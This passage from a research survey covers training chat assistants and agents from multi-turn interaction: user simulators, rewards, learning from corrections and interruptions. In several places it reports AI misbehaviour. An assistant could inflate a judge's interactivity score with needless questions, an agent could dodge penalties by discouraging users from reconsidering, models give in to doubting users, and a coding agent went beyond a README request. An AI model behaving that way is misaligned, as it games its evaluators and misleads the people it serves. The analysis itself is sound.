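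A judge that rated the helpfulness of single replies preferred the immediate code. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Without simulated turns, the full three-part formula slightly favored the question. With two or three simulated turns, the question's advantage became much larger, because by then it had led to a correct function.

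Wu and colleagues also trained separate models on the document task with different rewards. Rewards based on simulated future turns gave better results than any of the immediate rewards, including the one that combined all three parts. This suggests that the improvement depends on the simulated turns and not only on adding an interactivity rating. Simulating more turns, up to three, generally helped, but each extra turn requires more computation during training, so they chose two as a compromise.

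### Results with simulated users and with people

In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the higher-scoring replies in conversations where GPT-4o had played the assistant. They then continued training on new conversations where Llama played the assistant. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning from GPT-4o, a stronger model. For comparison, they also prompted the original Llama model to ask clarifying questions.

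| Task | Measure | Original model | With prompt to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Overlap with the goal article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| | Tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| | Interactivity (0–100) | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code | Programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| | Tokens per conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| | Interactivity (0–100) | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
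| Math | Correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| | Tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| | Interactivity (0–100) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The paper summarizes these results as an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline. On the 200 math problems, the difference between 12.5% and 16.5% is eight problems.

The study with 201 people is better evidence because it didn't involve a simulator. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. About 57% of its users rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original model. The version with the prompt was the slowest of the three, and one of its users complained that it kept asking the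 same questions.

Two features of the study favored an assistant that asks questions. Participants wrote notes about their topic beforehand and were instructed to share them gradually instead of pasting them in at the start. They also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so they couldn't take a good first draft and leave. Some real users also hold back details, but an assistant that asks questions could save less time for those who put everything they know into the first message.

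### Asking questions and being steerable

Most of the measured gain is in interactivity, which a language model rated during both training and testing. The judge's instructions reserve the top score for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". An assistant could therefore raise its score by asking more questions, even if the answers didn't improve the result.

As a rough estimate, putting the document averages from the table into the reward formula gives CollabLLM a gain over the original model of 0.046 for overlap with the goal, 0.049 for fewer tokens and 0.46 for interactivity. Interactivity would account for more than 80% of the increase. Its actual share may have been smaller, because preferred replies in the document training data earned only 0.31 on average, less than the formula gives for these test results, which suggests that the scaling may have been different.

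Of the three tasks, the document task comes closest to testing steerability. The user has a target text that the assistant can't see, and the score measures how close the two get to it. People wrote the targets, unlike in the test by Vafa and colleagues, so a low score may reflect a producibility gap as well as a steerability gap. Overlap with the target rose by 5% compared with the prompted model, the smallest improvement among the three tasks, while interactivity rose by 48%.

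Wu and colleagues also took the model they had trained on coding conversations and tested it on questions about short stories. Some questions were ambiguous, and the assistant should ask for clarification on those and answer the rest directly. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
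| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

CollabLLM recognized many more of the ambiguous questions than the original Llama did, but it also asked for clarification of more than a quarter of the clear ones. If missing an ambiguous question is as bad as asking about a clear one, CollabLLM does better than the original Llama only when at least a third of questions are ambiguous. The results are still evidence that it can somewhat distinguish the two kinds of question, because a model that asked at random would ask equally often about both.

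Asking questions can make an assistant easier to steer when the user has a preference but hasn't thought to mention it. It helps less with other parts of steering. An assistant could ask the tenant three sensible questions, then ignore a correction to the date or rewrite paragraphs the tenant liked. None of these experiments separately measured whether the assistant followed corrections or made unwanted changes. One CollabLLM user said the assistant had asked for information they had already provided, which suggests that asking a question and using the answer are different skills.

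### Training with more realistic users

A role-playing language model may be a poor substitute for a person, because developers have trained it to be a clear and cooperative assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a simulator, UserLM, to predict the messages of real users in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT. When UserLM replaced a role-playing GPT-4o as the user, the GPT-4o assistant's performance on coding and math tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

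A more difficult simulated user isn't necessarily a better one to train with. Suh and colleagues tested this by training several copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changing only the simulator. Every simulator was a version of the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- The basic role-player invented all of the user's messages, following a prompt from CollabLLM.
- A second role-player started from a real user's first message and invented the rest.
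- A third also took on different personas, such as an impatient user.
- The fitted simulator started from a real first message too, but the researchers had fine-tuned it on real users' messages from WildChat.

The conversations had at most five exchanges. Two language models then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, and the average score was the reward. The judges saw a summary of what the user wanted. The assistant did not see this summary.

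Suh and colleagues evaluated the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark in which models continue 1,024 real conversations and judges check each reply against a list of requirements. They also ran a study with 283 people, who wrote with two assistants side by side. At every turn, participants chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. The win rates below are against the untrained assistant, with a tie counting as half a win.

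| Simulator used in training | WildBench requirements met | WildBench win rate | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-player, real first message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fitted to real users | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The study found no clear benefit from training with the basic role-player, whose result with people had a 95% confidence interval of 46.5% to 54.9%. The interval for the fitted simulator was 54.3% to 61.8%. In a direct comparison, people preferred the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

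The role-player had seemed much more effective during training. The assistant trained with it rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in helpfulness when talking to the role-player. With the fitted simulator, the same assistant scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 82.5. The first assistant had evidently learned to do well with one kind of simulated user.

The human study doesn't show how much of the difference came from fitting the simulator, because the basic role-player also invented the first message, while the fitted simulator started from a real one. On WildBench, using a real first message accounted for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the two assistants. Adding personas gained another 1.1 points, so about half of the difference remained.

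Using a larger model to role-play the user brought no significant improvement. But with simulators fitted to real messages, increasing the size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of requirements met from 60.7% to 64.8%. A more capable model may write more fluently without behaving more like a person, whereas fitting it to real messages uses its extra capacity to imitate people.

The gains seem to be more in quality than in control. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator improved most over the untrained one on neutrality, specific detail and clarity. It did not improve significantly on length and format requirements, which are among the easiest instructions to check. Some participants rejected its replies because they were too long or too literary. The reward was a general helpfulness score, so an assistant could score higher by writing better prose without becoming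 easier to direct.

As with Anthropic's turn-by-turn ratings, participants never saw how the conversation would have continued after a rejected reply, so an assistant that asked a useful question could still lose the comparison.

### What this means for CollabLLM

The failure of the basic role-player weakens CollabLLM's simulated results. GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, so the gains might partly reflect adaptation to that model. The failure doesn't invalidate the study with 201 people, in which an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator did better.

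Suh and colleagues borrowed CollabLLM's prompt for the simulated user but not its reward. Their judges used a helpfulness rubric that Wu and colleagues had tested as an immediate reward for single replies, where it did worse than a reward that looked ahead to later turns. Suh and colleagues' reward also had no reference result, token penalty or interactivity rating. Their assistant was smaller, and it trained on general conversation instead of three specific tasks. Any of these differences could explain why role-playing users helped in one study and not in the other.

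The results suggest that CollabLLM might improve if it used a fitted simulator, but neither study tried that combination. It would also be useful to test a CollabLLM model with people who have a definite goal, and to measure both how closely they reach it and how they rate the experience.

### Rewarding progress and learning about the user

Other researchers have changed the reward. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight practice environments, including travel booking and guessing games, in which a language model plays the user but fixed rules award the points. They found that the method of scoring the whole conversation mattered more than how they divided the credit among turns. One of their scoring methods gives more weight to early progress:

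$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the progress made in turn $j$ of $T$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.8$, discovering a traveler's preference is worth a full point in the first turn but about half a point in the fourth. The assistant therefore has an incentive to learn preferences early, even though asking questions earns no explicit reward.

CURIO, a method that Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, rewards an assistant for learning about its user. The model maintains a belief $b_t$, a set of probabilities for the different types of user it might be talking to. At each turn, its reward is

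$$r_t = R_t + \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the ordinary reward and $\phi$ measures how accurate the belief is. Suppose a tutor thinks that each of four learning styles is equally likely, so it gives the student's actual style a probability of 25%. If the student's next reply raises that to 60%, the bonus is 0.35 when $\gamma = 1$. A further question that reveals nothing earns no bonus.

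With $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy. Ten questions that together raise the probability from 25% to 60% earn the same total as one question that does so. This makes the reward harder to earn with unnecessary questions than an interactivity rating would be. In education and fitness conversations with simulated users, the method was better than an ordinary multi-turn preference reward at learning users' preferences and adapting to them.

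However, Wan and colleagues assume that the user's type stays fixed during a conversation. That may be reasonable for a learning style or an old injury, but not for the purpose of the tenant's letter. If the tenant changed that purpose after the first draft, a belief that had been accurate would be out of date.

### Simulators that judge the assistant

In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, one model played the user and two others judged the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) uses one model for both jobs. Before writing each message, the simulator privately assesses the assistant's last reply, giving a short thought and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. The average rating over the conversation becomes the assistant's reward.

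An assistant trained on the simulator's own ratings met 41.4% of WildBench requirements, compared with 41.1% when a separate judge supplied the reward and 28.8% before training. The two sources of reward led to no clear difference in quality, but using the simulator's ratings required less than half as much computation.

The choice of simulator also made little difference here. With a separate judge, the assistant trained with a role-player met 39.8% of the requirements, and the one trained with a simulator fitted only to users' messages met 40.6%. All these simulated conversations started from a real user's message, so this experiment did not include the weakest role-players that Suh and colleagues tested.

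The satisfaction signal is also indirect. WildChat records what users wrote but not how satisfied they were, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer the users' thoughts and ratings from the conversations. In a separate dataset, the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a modest correlation of 0.38 with those of real users, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing model of the same size.

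Averaging satisfaction over turns also brings back some of the problems of thumbs-up ratings, since it could reward agreement and penalize a question that helps only in later turns.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, October 2026) uses a simulator's private thoughts to coach the assistant rather than to score it. After each conversation, a coaching model turns the simulator's thoughts and next message into a note on how the assistant could have improved its reply. Training then puts more weight on the words that the assistant would have been more likely to write if it had seen the note. After training, the assistant works without the notes.

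To make the thoughts more realistic, the researchers used conversations in which real users had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. They also trained the simulator to show 13 awkward behaviors, such as gradually changing its requirements or not answering a clarifying question.

Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The coaching notes raised the average to 31.1. Phan and colleagues tested the agents with nine simulators not used in their training, and both improvements appeared with all nine. They did not test the agents with people, so it isn't known whether the improvements carry over to human users.

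The same paper gives a strong reason to want such a test. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with real users 63.6% of the time. When leading language models played the user, it succeeded between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time. A developer relying on those simulated users would have thought the agent failed about half as often as it did with real users.

### Quality against the user's effort

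CollabLLM's token penalty treats effort as one part of a reward. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, propose a way to measure it alongside quality when evaluating finished conversations. For conversation $i$, their measure is

$$P_i = z(Q_i) - z(C_i), \qquad C_i = \text{user tokens} + 0.5 \times \text{assistant tokens}$$

$Q_i$ is the quality of the final result, and $z$ expresses each quantity as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task. The assistant's tokens count half because reading is usually faster than writing. If a conversation's quality is one standard deviation above average but its cost is two above, it scores −1, lower than an average conversation.

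Travel-planning sessions with the highest quality rating ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a 70-fold difference. Scoring only the final plan would treat these sessions as equally successful. Token counts are only a rough measure of effort, though, since they don't reflect how hard it was to check an answer or decide what to ask next.

The right amount of interaction also depended on the task. When people worked with an AI agent to write up related research, longer sessions tended to produce better results, with a correlation of 0.55 between quality and cost. When they made charts, the correlation was −0.48, perhaps because long sessions often meant that something had gone wrong. A fixed penalty per token could therefore discourage useful discussion in one task and be too lenient in another.

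Asking users how they felt would not reliably reveal how much effort a session took. In three of the four tasks, users of the agents were somewhat less satisfied with sessions that took more effort, at a given level of quality. In the chart task, however, users who put in more effort were more confident in the result, even though it was no better. Four other ratings showed no clear relationship with effort.

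Imai and colleagues also found that assistants asked probing questions in 44% of their turns in the most productive quarter of sessions and 27% in the least productive quarter. The authors recommend that assistants ask for clarification early, so that users have less to correct later.

The percentages overstate the evidence for that recommendation. The assistants asked about 1.8 probing questions per session in both groups. The share was higher in the productive sessions because those sessions were shorter, partly because the measure subtracts cost. The comparison is also only a correlation, so easier requests might explain both the shorter sessions and the smaller number of problems.

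The groups differed more clearly in how often users had to make repairs, which averaged 0.83 per session in the least productive group and 0.22 in the most productive. Longer sessions leave more room for repairs, so this doesn't prove that better questions would have prevented them. But every repair takes user effort that a score for the final result leaves out, and the repair usually contains information about what the assistant got wrong.

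## Learning from what the user says next

When the tenant writes that the boiler broke in February, not March, the message identifies the error, which a thumbs-down would not. Such messages are common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. About 26.5% returned to an earlier request with feedback or a revision, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After a conversation's fifth turn, feedback and revisions made up 83% of user messages.

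A developer has to convert a user's complaint into a score or a better answer before training on it. Some researchers rescore the words of the original answer, some have a model write an improved answer, and others give credit to whatever the assistant did just before the user reacted.

### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

A model that has just read a complaint can often fix its answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn this ability into a training signal:

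1. The model answers a request, and the user sends a follow-up.
2. The same model gets the original request again, this time with the follow-up included as guidance.
3. Instead of writing a new answer, it computes how probable each word of the old one would now be.
4. Training makes the words that gained probability more likely and the words that lost it less likely.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token of its answer without the follow-up, and $q_i$ the probability that it gives to the same token with the follow-up. The advantage of that token is

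$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

Both probabilities take the earlier part of the answer as given.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The complaint makes "YES" more probable and the filler after it less probable. Invented probabilities show how the arithmetic works:

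| Part of the answer | Probability before the complaint | Probability after it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| the comma | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

In this illustration, the comma gets the largest penalty because the model should have stopped before it. Once the comma is in place, more words are bound to follow, so "water" gets a smaller penalty. A single score for the whole answer would have penalized "YES" along with the rest.

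The update is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that each token has its own advantage. On average, it is equivalent to training the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the follow-up, so the method is a form of self-distillation. An unrelated follow-up barely changes the token probabilities. When a user receives an email draft and then asks for 27 × 4, for example, the advantages are close to zero.

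Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes what the user really wants. One assumption is that the model treats the follow-up as evidence about which answer came before it. Taken literally, this assumption would reverse the lesson of the example, because a complaint about extra words is most likely to follow a wordy answer. The method works because the prompt tells the model to use the follow-up as guidance, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

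### Results of training on real follow-ups

The training data came from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of user feedback. Its 14,000 conversations with at least one follow-up yielded about 50,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so the models in training were rescoring text that other models had written.

Each cell gives the score before and after training:

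| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, math and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B, after imitation | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

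Most of the gains are small, and Qwen3-4B got slightly worse at math and coding. Still, the follow-ups contained useful information. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the recorded answers instead reduced its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Training Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat, rather than on conversations selected for feedback, raised its AlpacaEval score by 1.4 points instead of 2.6 and lowered its math and coding score by 0.6.

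The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a summarizing task, a simulated user preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly answers. The trained Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. In another run, the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. A third experiment introduced three compatible preferences, such as avoiding emojis and leaving out filler praise, one at a time, and the model learned each without losing the earlier ones.

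These win rates measure only style. The same model played the user and judged the summaries, and it was instructed to ignore factual correctness. Describing the user's preferences in the prompt worked about as well in some cases, so the method's main benefit may be that the user doesn't have to write them down.

### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). When a user follows up on a request with feedback, Llama-3.1-8B uses that feedback to revise the earlier answer. DPO then trains the model to prefer the revision to the original. The training prompt includes a short summary of the user's preferences, which the model infers from their past conversations.

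A second version of RLHI covers requests that received no follow-up. The model writes 64 answers to each request, and a reward model given the summary picks the best and worst as a pair.

The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 preferred each model's reply over ChatGPT's original reply, in conversations from 100 users held out for testing.

| Training | First turns | Later turns | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|
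| None | 36.3% | 30.9% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the follow-up | 47.2% | 45.9% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 57.0% | 49.9% | 52.0% |
| Reward model with the user summary | 50.3% | 51.7% | 51.3% |

Ten human raters also preferred both versions of RLHI to the model without RLHI training, in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. But guided rewrites produced about 70% of their gain even when the rewriting model never saw the user's feedback, so much of the improvement came from training on better answers in general.

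The guided rewrites also relied heavily on a reward model, which discarded any rewrite that scored below the original. Further filters removed unclear requests. The follow-ups alone were too noisy to help much, and all this filtering raised the gain on the user-based test from 2.5 points to 23.4.

Another weakness of the pairs was that the users had never seen the answers their complaints were used to correct. The researchers had Llama recreate the assistant's side of each conversation from the surrounding messages, to avoid training on ChatGPT's text.

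### Crediting the step before the reaction

An agent may send several messages and commands before its user replies. If the task eventually succeeds, an ordinary outcome reward gives the same credit to a mistake and to the step that repaired it. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use the user's next reaction to tell them apart. Their method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment, gives each reaction a value:

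- +1 if the user confirms, ends the conversation satisfied or supplies information the agent asked for,
- 0 if the reply is vague or malformed,
- −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or has a change of mind.

The value applies to everything the agent did since the user's previous message. As in GRPO, the method compares it with the values that other attempts at the same task received at the same turn. The combined advantage is

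$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\, A_{\text{reaction}}$$

Suppose two of four attempts at a task succeed, so that each successful one has an outcome advantage of 1. At the second turn, users confirm the agent's step in three attempts and challenge it in the fourth, where the agent later recovers and succeeds. The reaction advantage is 0.58 for a confirmed step and −1.73 for the challenged one. Combining the two advantages gives the challenged step about 0.13 and the confirmed step in the other successful attempt 1.29. Training reinforces the mistake much less than the good step, even though both attempts succeeded.

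Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on airline and retail customer service with a simulated customer, then tested them on nine sets of tasks from the τ-bench family of customer-service benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate was 40.6%, compared with 34.7% when trained on outcomes alone. The 14-billion-parameter model's was 52.7%, compared with 42.5%.

Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from two sets of telecom tasks, where its success rates rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. On the other seven sets, its average rose by only about 0.4 points, while the smaller model's rose by about 2.7. In the telecom tasks, customers change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message usually shows whether the agent's instruction worked, whereas an airline customer may not know whether the agent changed the right booking.

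The content and timing of the reactions both mattered. In a single run with the smaller model, pairing each reaction with the wrong turn gave an average of 33.9%, and random reactions gave 32.7%, both slightly below the 34.7% from outcomes alone. Reversing the signs of the reactions reduced the average to 15.1%. However, the simulator privately labeled its own reactions as it wrote them. A system trained on real users would have the harder task of inferring the labels from their messages.

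### How often people correct an assistant

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analyzed 249,834 conversations held on the Claude website in April and May 2026. Anthropic's software classified them so that the researchers saw only grouped results. Friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, appeared in 49.7% of conversations. Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of these. Half of the conversations with friction, or about a quarter of all conversations, included a direct repair, such as correcting the model or supplying missing material.

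When users made a repair, friction led to something useful, such as a clearer request or a better answer, in 61.8% of cases. The figure was 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. These results are encouraging for methods that learn from corrections. But the user's request was at least part of the cause in 61% of conversations with friction, usually because it left something out. A follow-up that fills such a gap doesn't show that the answer was a bad response to the original request.

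People who give up leave no such evidence. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had language models look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. They found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the conversations with failures, the user gave no open sign of a problem, and the failure was clearly visible in only 12%. The most common pattern was "the walkaway", in which the conversation simply ends.

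The 79% figure partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user wrote only one message and so never reacted to an answer. Among longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the requests and found far fewer failures. Most of these were still invisible, but the test used only conversations with a single user message, where a failure could hardly have been visible.

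Even when users reply, their messages are a poor guide to whether they were satisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could recognize dissatisfaction from the user's next message, using 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The best method scored about 33% on a measure where random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%. Some models mistook an ordinary change of topic for a complaint.

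Self-distillation can lead to the opposite error. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that their method sometimes treats a change of topic as weak approval. But Shao and colleagues report that users sometimes respond to friction by changing the subject. Training could therefore slightly reinforce an answer that made the user give up.

### Thanks for a failed attempt

A polite reply can do more damage than no reply if a system takes it for approval. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated small models that keep learning while in use. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store, and each night it trained on the attempts that had been judged successful. When attempts were judged by their true outcomes, the model's test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its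 own attempts, its score reached about 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge each attempt from the customer's reaction. One simulated customer received nothing and replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave that attempt its top score. In three of five runs, the model being trained learned from between one and three such replies on the first night, and its scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. Each night had so few lessons that a single bad one could make up most of the training.

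An improved judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. It misread polite complaints and give-ups as success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most 10% of their lessons were failures, so bad lessons don't readily explain the decline. However, the runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 when the true outcome was the judge. Kongsilp does not identify the cause, but suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether having so few is responsible.

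Interpreting users' reactions more accurately doesn't help when users don't know what happened. In a customer-service test based on τ²-bench, customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the right change in the company's database, so they thanked it even when it had failed, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4%. Customers' reactions account for only part of this decline. Training only on true successes also reduced the score, to 13%, perhaps because most of those successes came from one type of task.

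The models in this study were tiny, and they mostly learned to complete a purchase in the store. Kongsilp also designed the store's customers to be polite about failures, and real users may be less polite. Shao and colleagues classed 81.5% of conversations as blunt and 5.6% as polite. The danger is also greatest for a system that trains on apparent successes. RLHI's guided rewrites use messages that contain feedback, so most polite farewells would go unused.

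### Mistaken and manipulative users

A user who wrongly rejects a correct answer also produces a training example. Self-distillation prompts the model to use the follow-up as guidance, so training will lower the probability of the correct words unless the model recognizes the user's mistake. *Room to Reconsider* showed that models sometimes give up right answers when a user merely expresses doubt. Such a concession harms one user within a conversation, but a model trained on it may give the wrong answer to others who never objected.

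Mistakes by different users may partly cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a common misconception or an organized campaign would not. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish honest feedback from manipulation, and that users could steer a continually trained model toward unsafe behavior. Shao and colleagues describe users who invoked urgency, emotional stakes or authority to get past a refusal. Hostile intent accounted for only 0.6% of friction, but Anthropic had already removed conversations that broke its rules.

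Jin and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, and they use a reward model that can filter out bad rewrites. This filter has the same limits as other answer-quality rewards. If the reward model gives higher scores to agreeable answers, a rewrite that gives in to a user's false objection could pass.

### Better first answers or better use of corrections?

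Self-distillation mostly trains the model to answer in a way that needs no correction. It changes the probability of an answer given the conversation before the follow-up. If a tenant corrects a draft that wrongly says the boiler broke in March, the correction therefore trains the first draft, not the second. This helps when the model could have anticipated the user's preference, but only the tenant knows when the boiler broke. Lowering the probability of "March" doesn't teach the model to leave a blank or ask for the month, either of which would serve the next tenant better.

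The method does train the model to follow corrections when a user has to repeat them. If the second draft still says March and the tenant complains again, the conversation already contains the right month, and training penalizes the model for ignoring it. Long conversations probably contain many such examples, but Kleine Buening and colleagues don't report results for them separately. Their main benchmarks mostly test single requests.

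The RLHI results by turn are more direct evidence. Rewrites guided by the user's follow-up raised the win rate by 9.8 points on first turns and 4.0 points on later ones, compared with rewrites made without it. Even the later turns include new requests as well as corrections, so the 4.0-point gain isn't a measure of uptake.

Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment rewards uptake more directly, because a repair that the user confirms earns separate credit. But it also penalizes the agent when the user changes their mind, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not have caused the change. If a good first draft makes the tenant realize that the letter should ask for a rent reduction, the draft has helped them steer, but the method penalizes the agent for it. An agent could avoid the penalty by giving users fewer reasons to reconsider.

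Training that reduces the corrections one user has to make can also increase the corrections another has to make. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a more formal version of a draft email, and training penalizes words such as "Hey" and "Just". The researchers expect the model to write more formal work emails afterwards. This is useful if the model serves only that user, but if everyone shares the model, people who liked the informal version have to ask for it, and the default moves toward the preferences of those who complain.

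Steerability depends on whether users can still get a different style by asking for it. The experiment in which a simulated user reversed their preferences shows that further training can undo a learned style, but it leaves open whether a model trained on 250 interactions with someone who wants short, casual answers would write a long, formal one the first time it was asked to.

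## Interrupting and redirecting an agent at work

In the previous section, users send follow-ups after the assistant has finished. An agent may work for minutes or hours before finishing, and a user who spots a mistake early shouldn't have to wait to point it out.

Suppose the tenant asks an agent to use the city's website to file a complaint about the boiler. The agent has found the form, entered the address and the dates, and ticked "urgent repair" when the tenant writes that they want a rent reduction instead. The agent has to drop the old goal, keep the address and the dates, and untick the box. If it starts over, it wastes the work it has done, but if it carries on without checking the form, it may file a rent claim as a repair request.

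A user can interrupt or redirect an agent only if the message reaches it while it is working, which depends on the interface. How the agent responds to the message depends on the model and its training. Failures of the two are easy to confuse because in both cases the user sees the agent carry on.

### How often people step in

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected records of developers using coding agents on their own projects. They first released the dataset in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions with 229,000 user messages. A language model sorted the messages that pushed back against the agent's work into three kinds:

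- corrections, which supply missing information, fix a misunderstanding or change the requirements,
- rejections, which refuse the work or tell the agent to undo it,
- failure reports, which tell the agent that something doesn't work.

Users pushed back in one of these ways in 45.7% of turns and stopped the agent mid-task in another 4.5%, about half of all turns in total. In the April release the total was about 44%. The agents rarely checked with the user. They called their question-asking tool about 8,600 times, or fewer than four times per 100 user messages.

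In one session, a user asked an agent to update a README, the text file that introduces a software project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and sent the original request again, word for word. The user's goal hadn't changed, which seems to be typical. Baumann and colleagues found that users who kept a stable goal and corrected the details were the most common type, while users who changed the goal accounted for 8% of sessions or fewer.

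Users are also especially likely to interrupt a coding agent when it is about to carry out a plan. Some agents write a plan and then leave "plan mode" to start the work. That step makes up 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. This is a sensible time to stop an agent because it hasn't changed any code yet.

The pushback figures are approximate. The labeling model agreed with human experts on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, and on the exact kind in 67. The developers all chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions in which the user gave up and discarded all the work are probably missing from the data.

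Pushback isn't always the agent's fault either, since the user may have changed the requirements. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page labels each exchange 1 if the developer accepted the agent's work and 0 if the next message pushed back. The page presents these labels as observational data, not as a reward. Training on them as a reward would penalize an agent whenever its user changed the requirements. The customer-service method in the previous section has the same flaw.

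### Getting the message in

In an ordinary chat, the model receives no new input while it writes. Most voice assistants add separate software that guesses when the user has started or finished speaking, and this software is much less capable than the model it controls.

Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, describes a model that works without this software. It alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and producing 200 milliseconds of output, so it continues to take in what the user is doing while it answers. If the user cuts in, the model can stop within a fraction of a second. It can also keep talking, for example when the user only says "uh-huh".

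The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that the model still can't listen and speak at the same instant. It switches between the two in very small steps, as did earlier voice systems such as Moshi. Thinking Machines acknowledges those systems but describes them as smaller models built for speed rather than intelligence.

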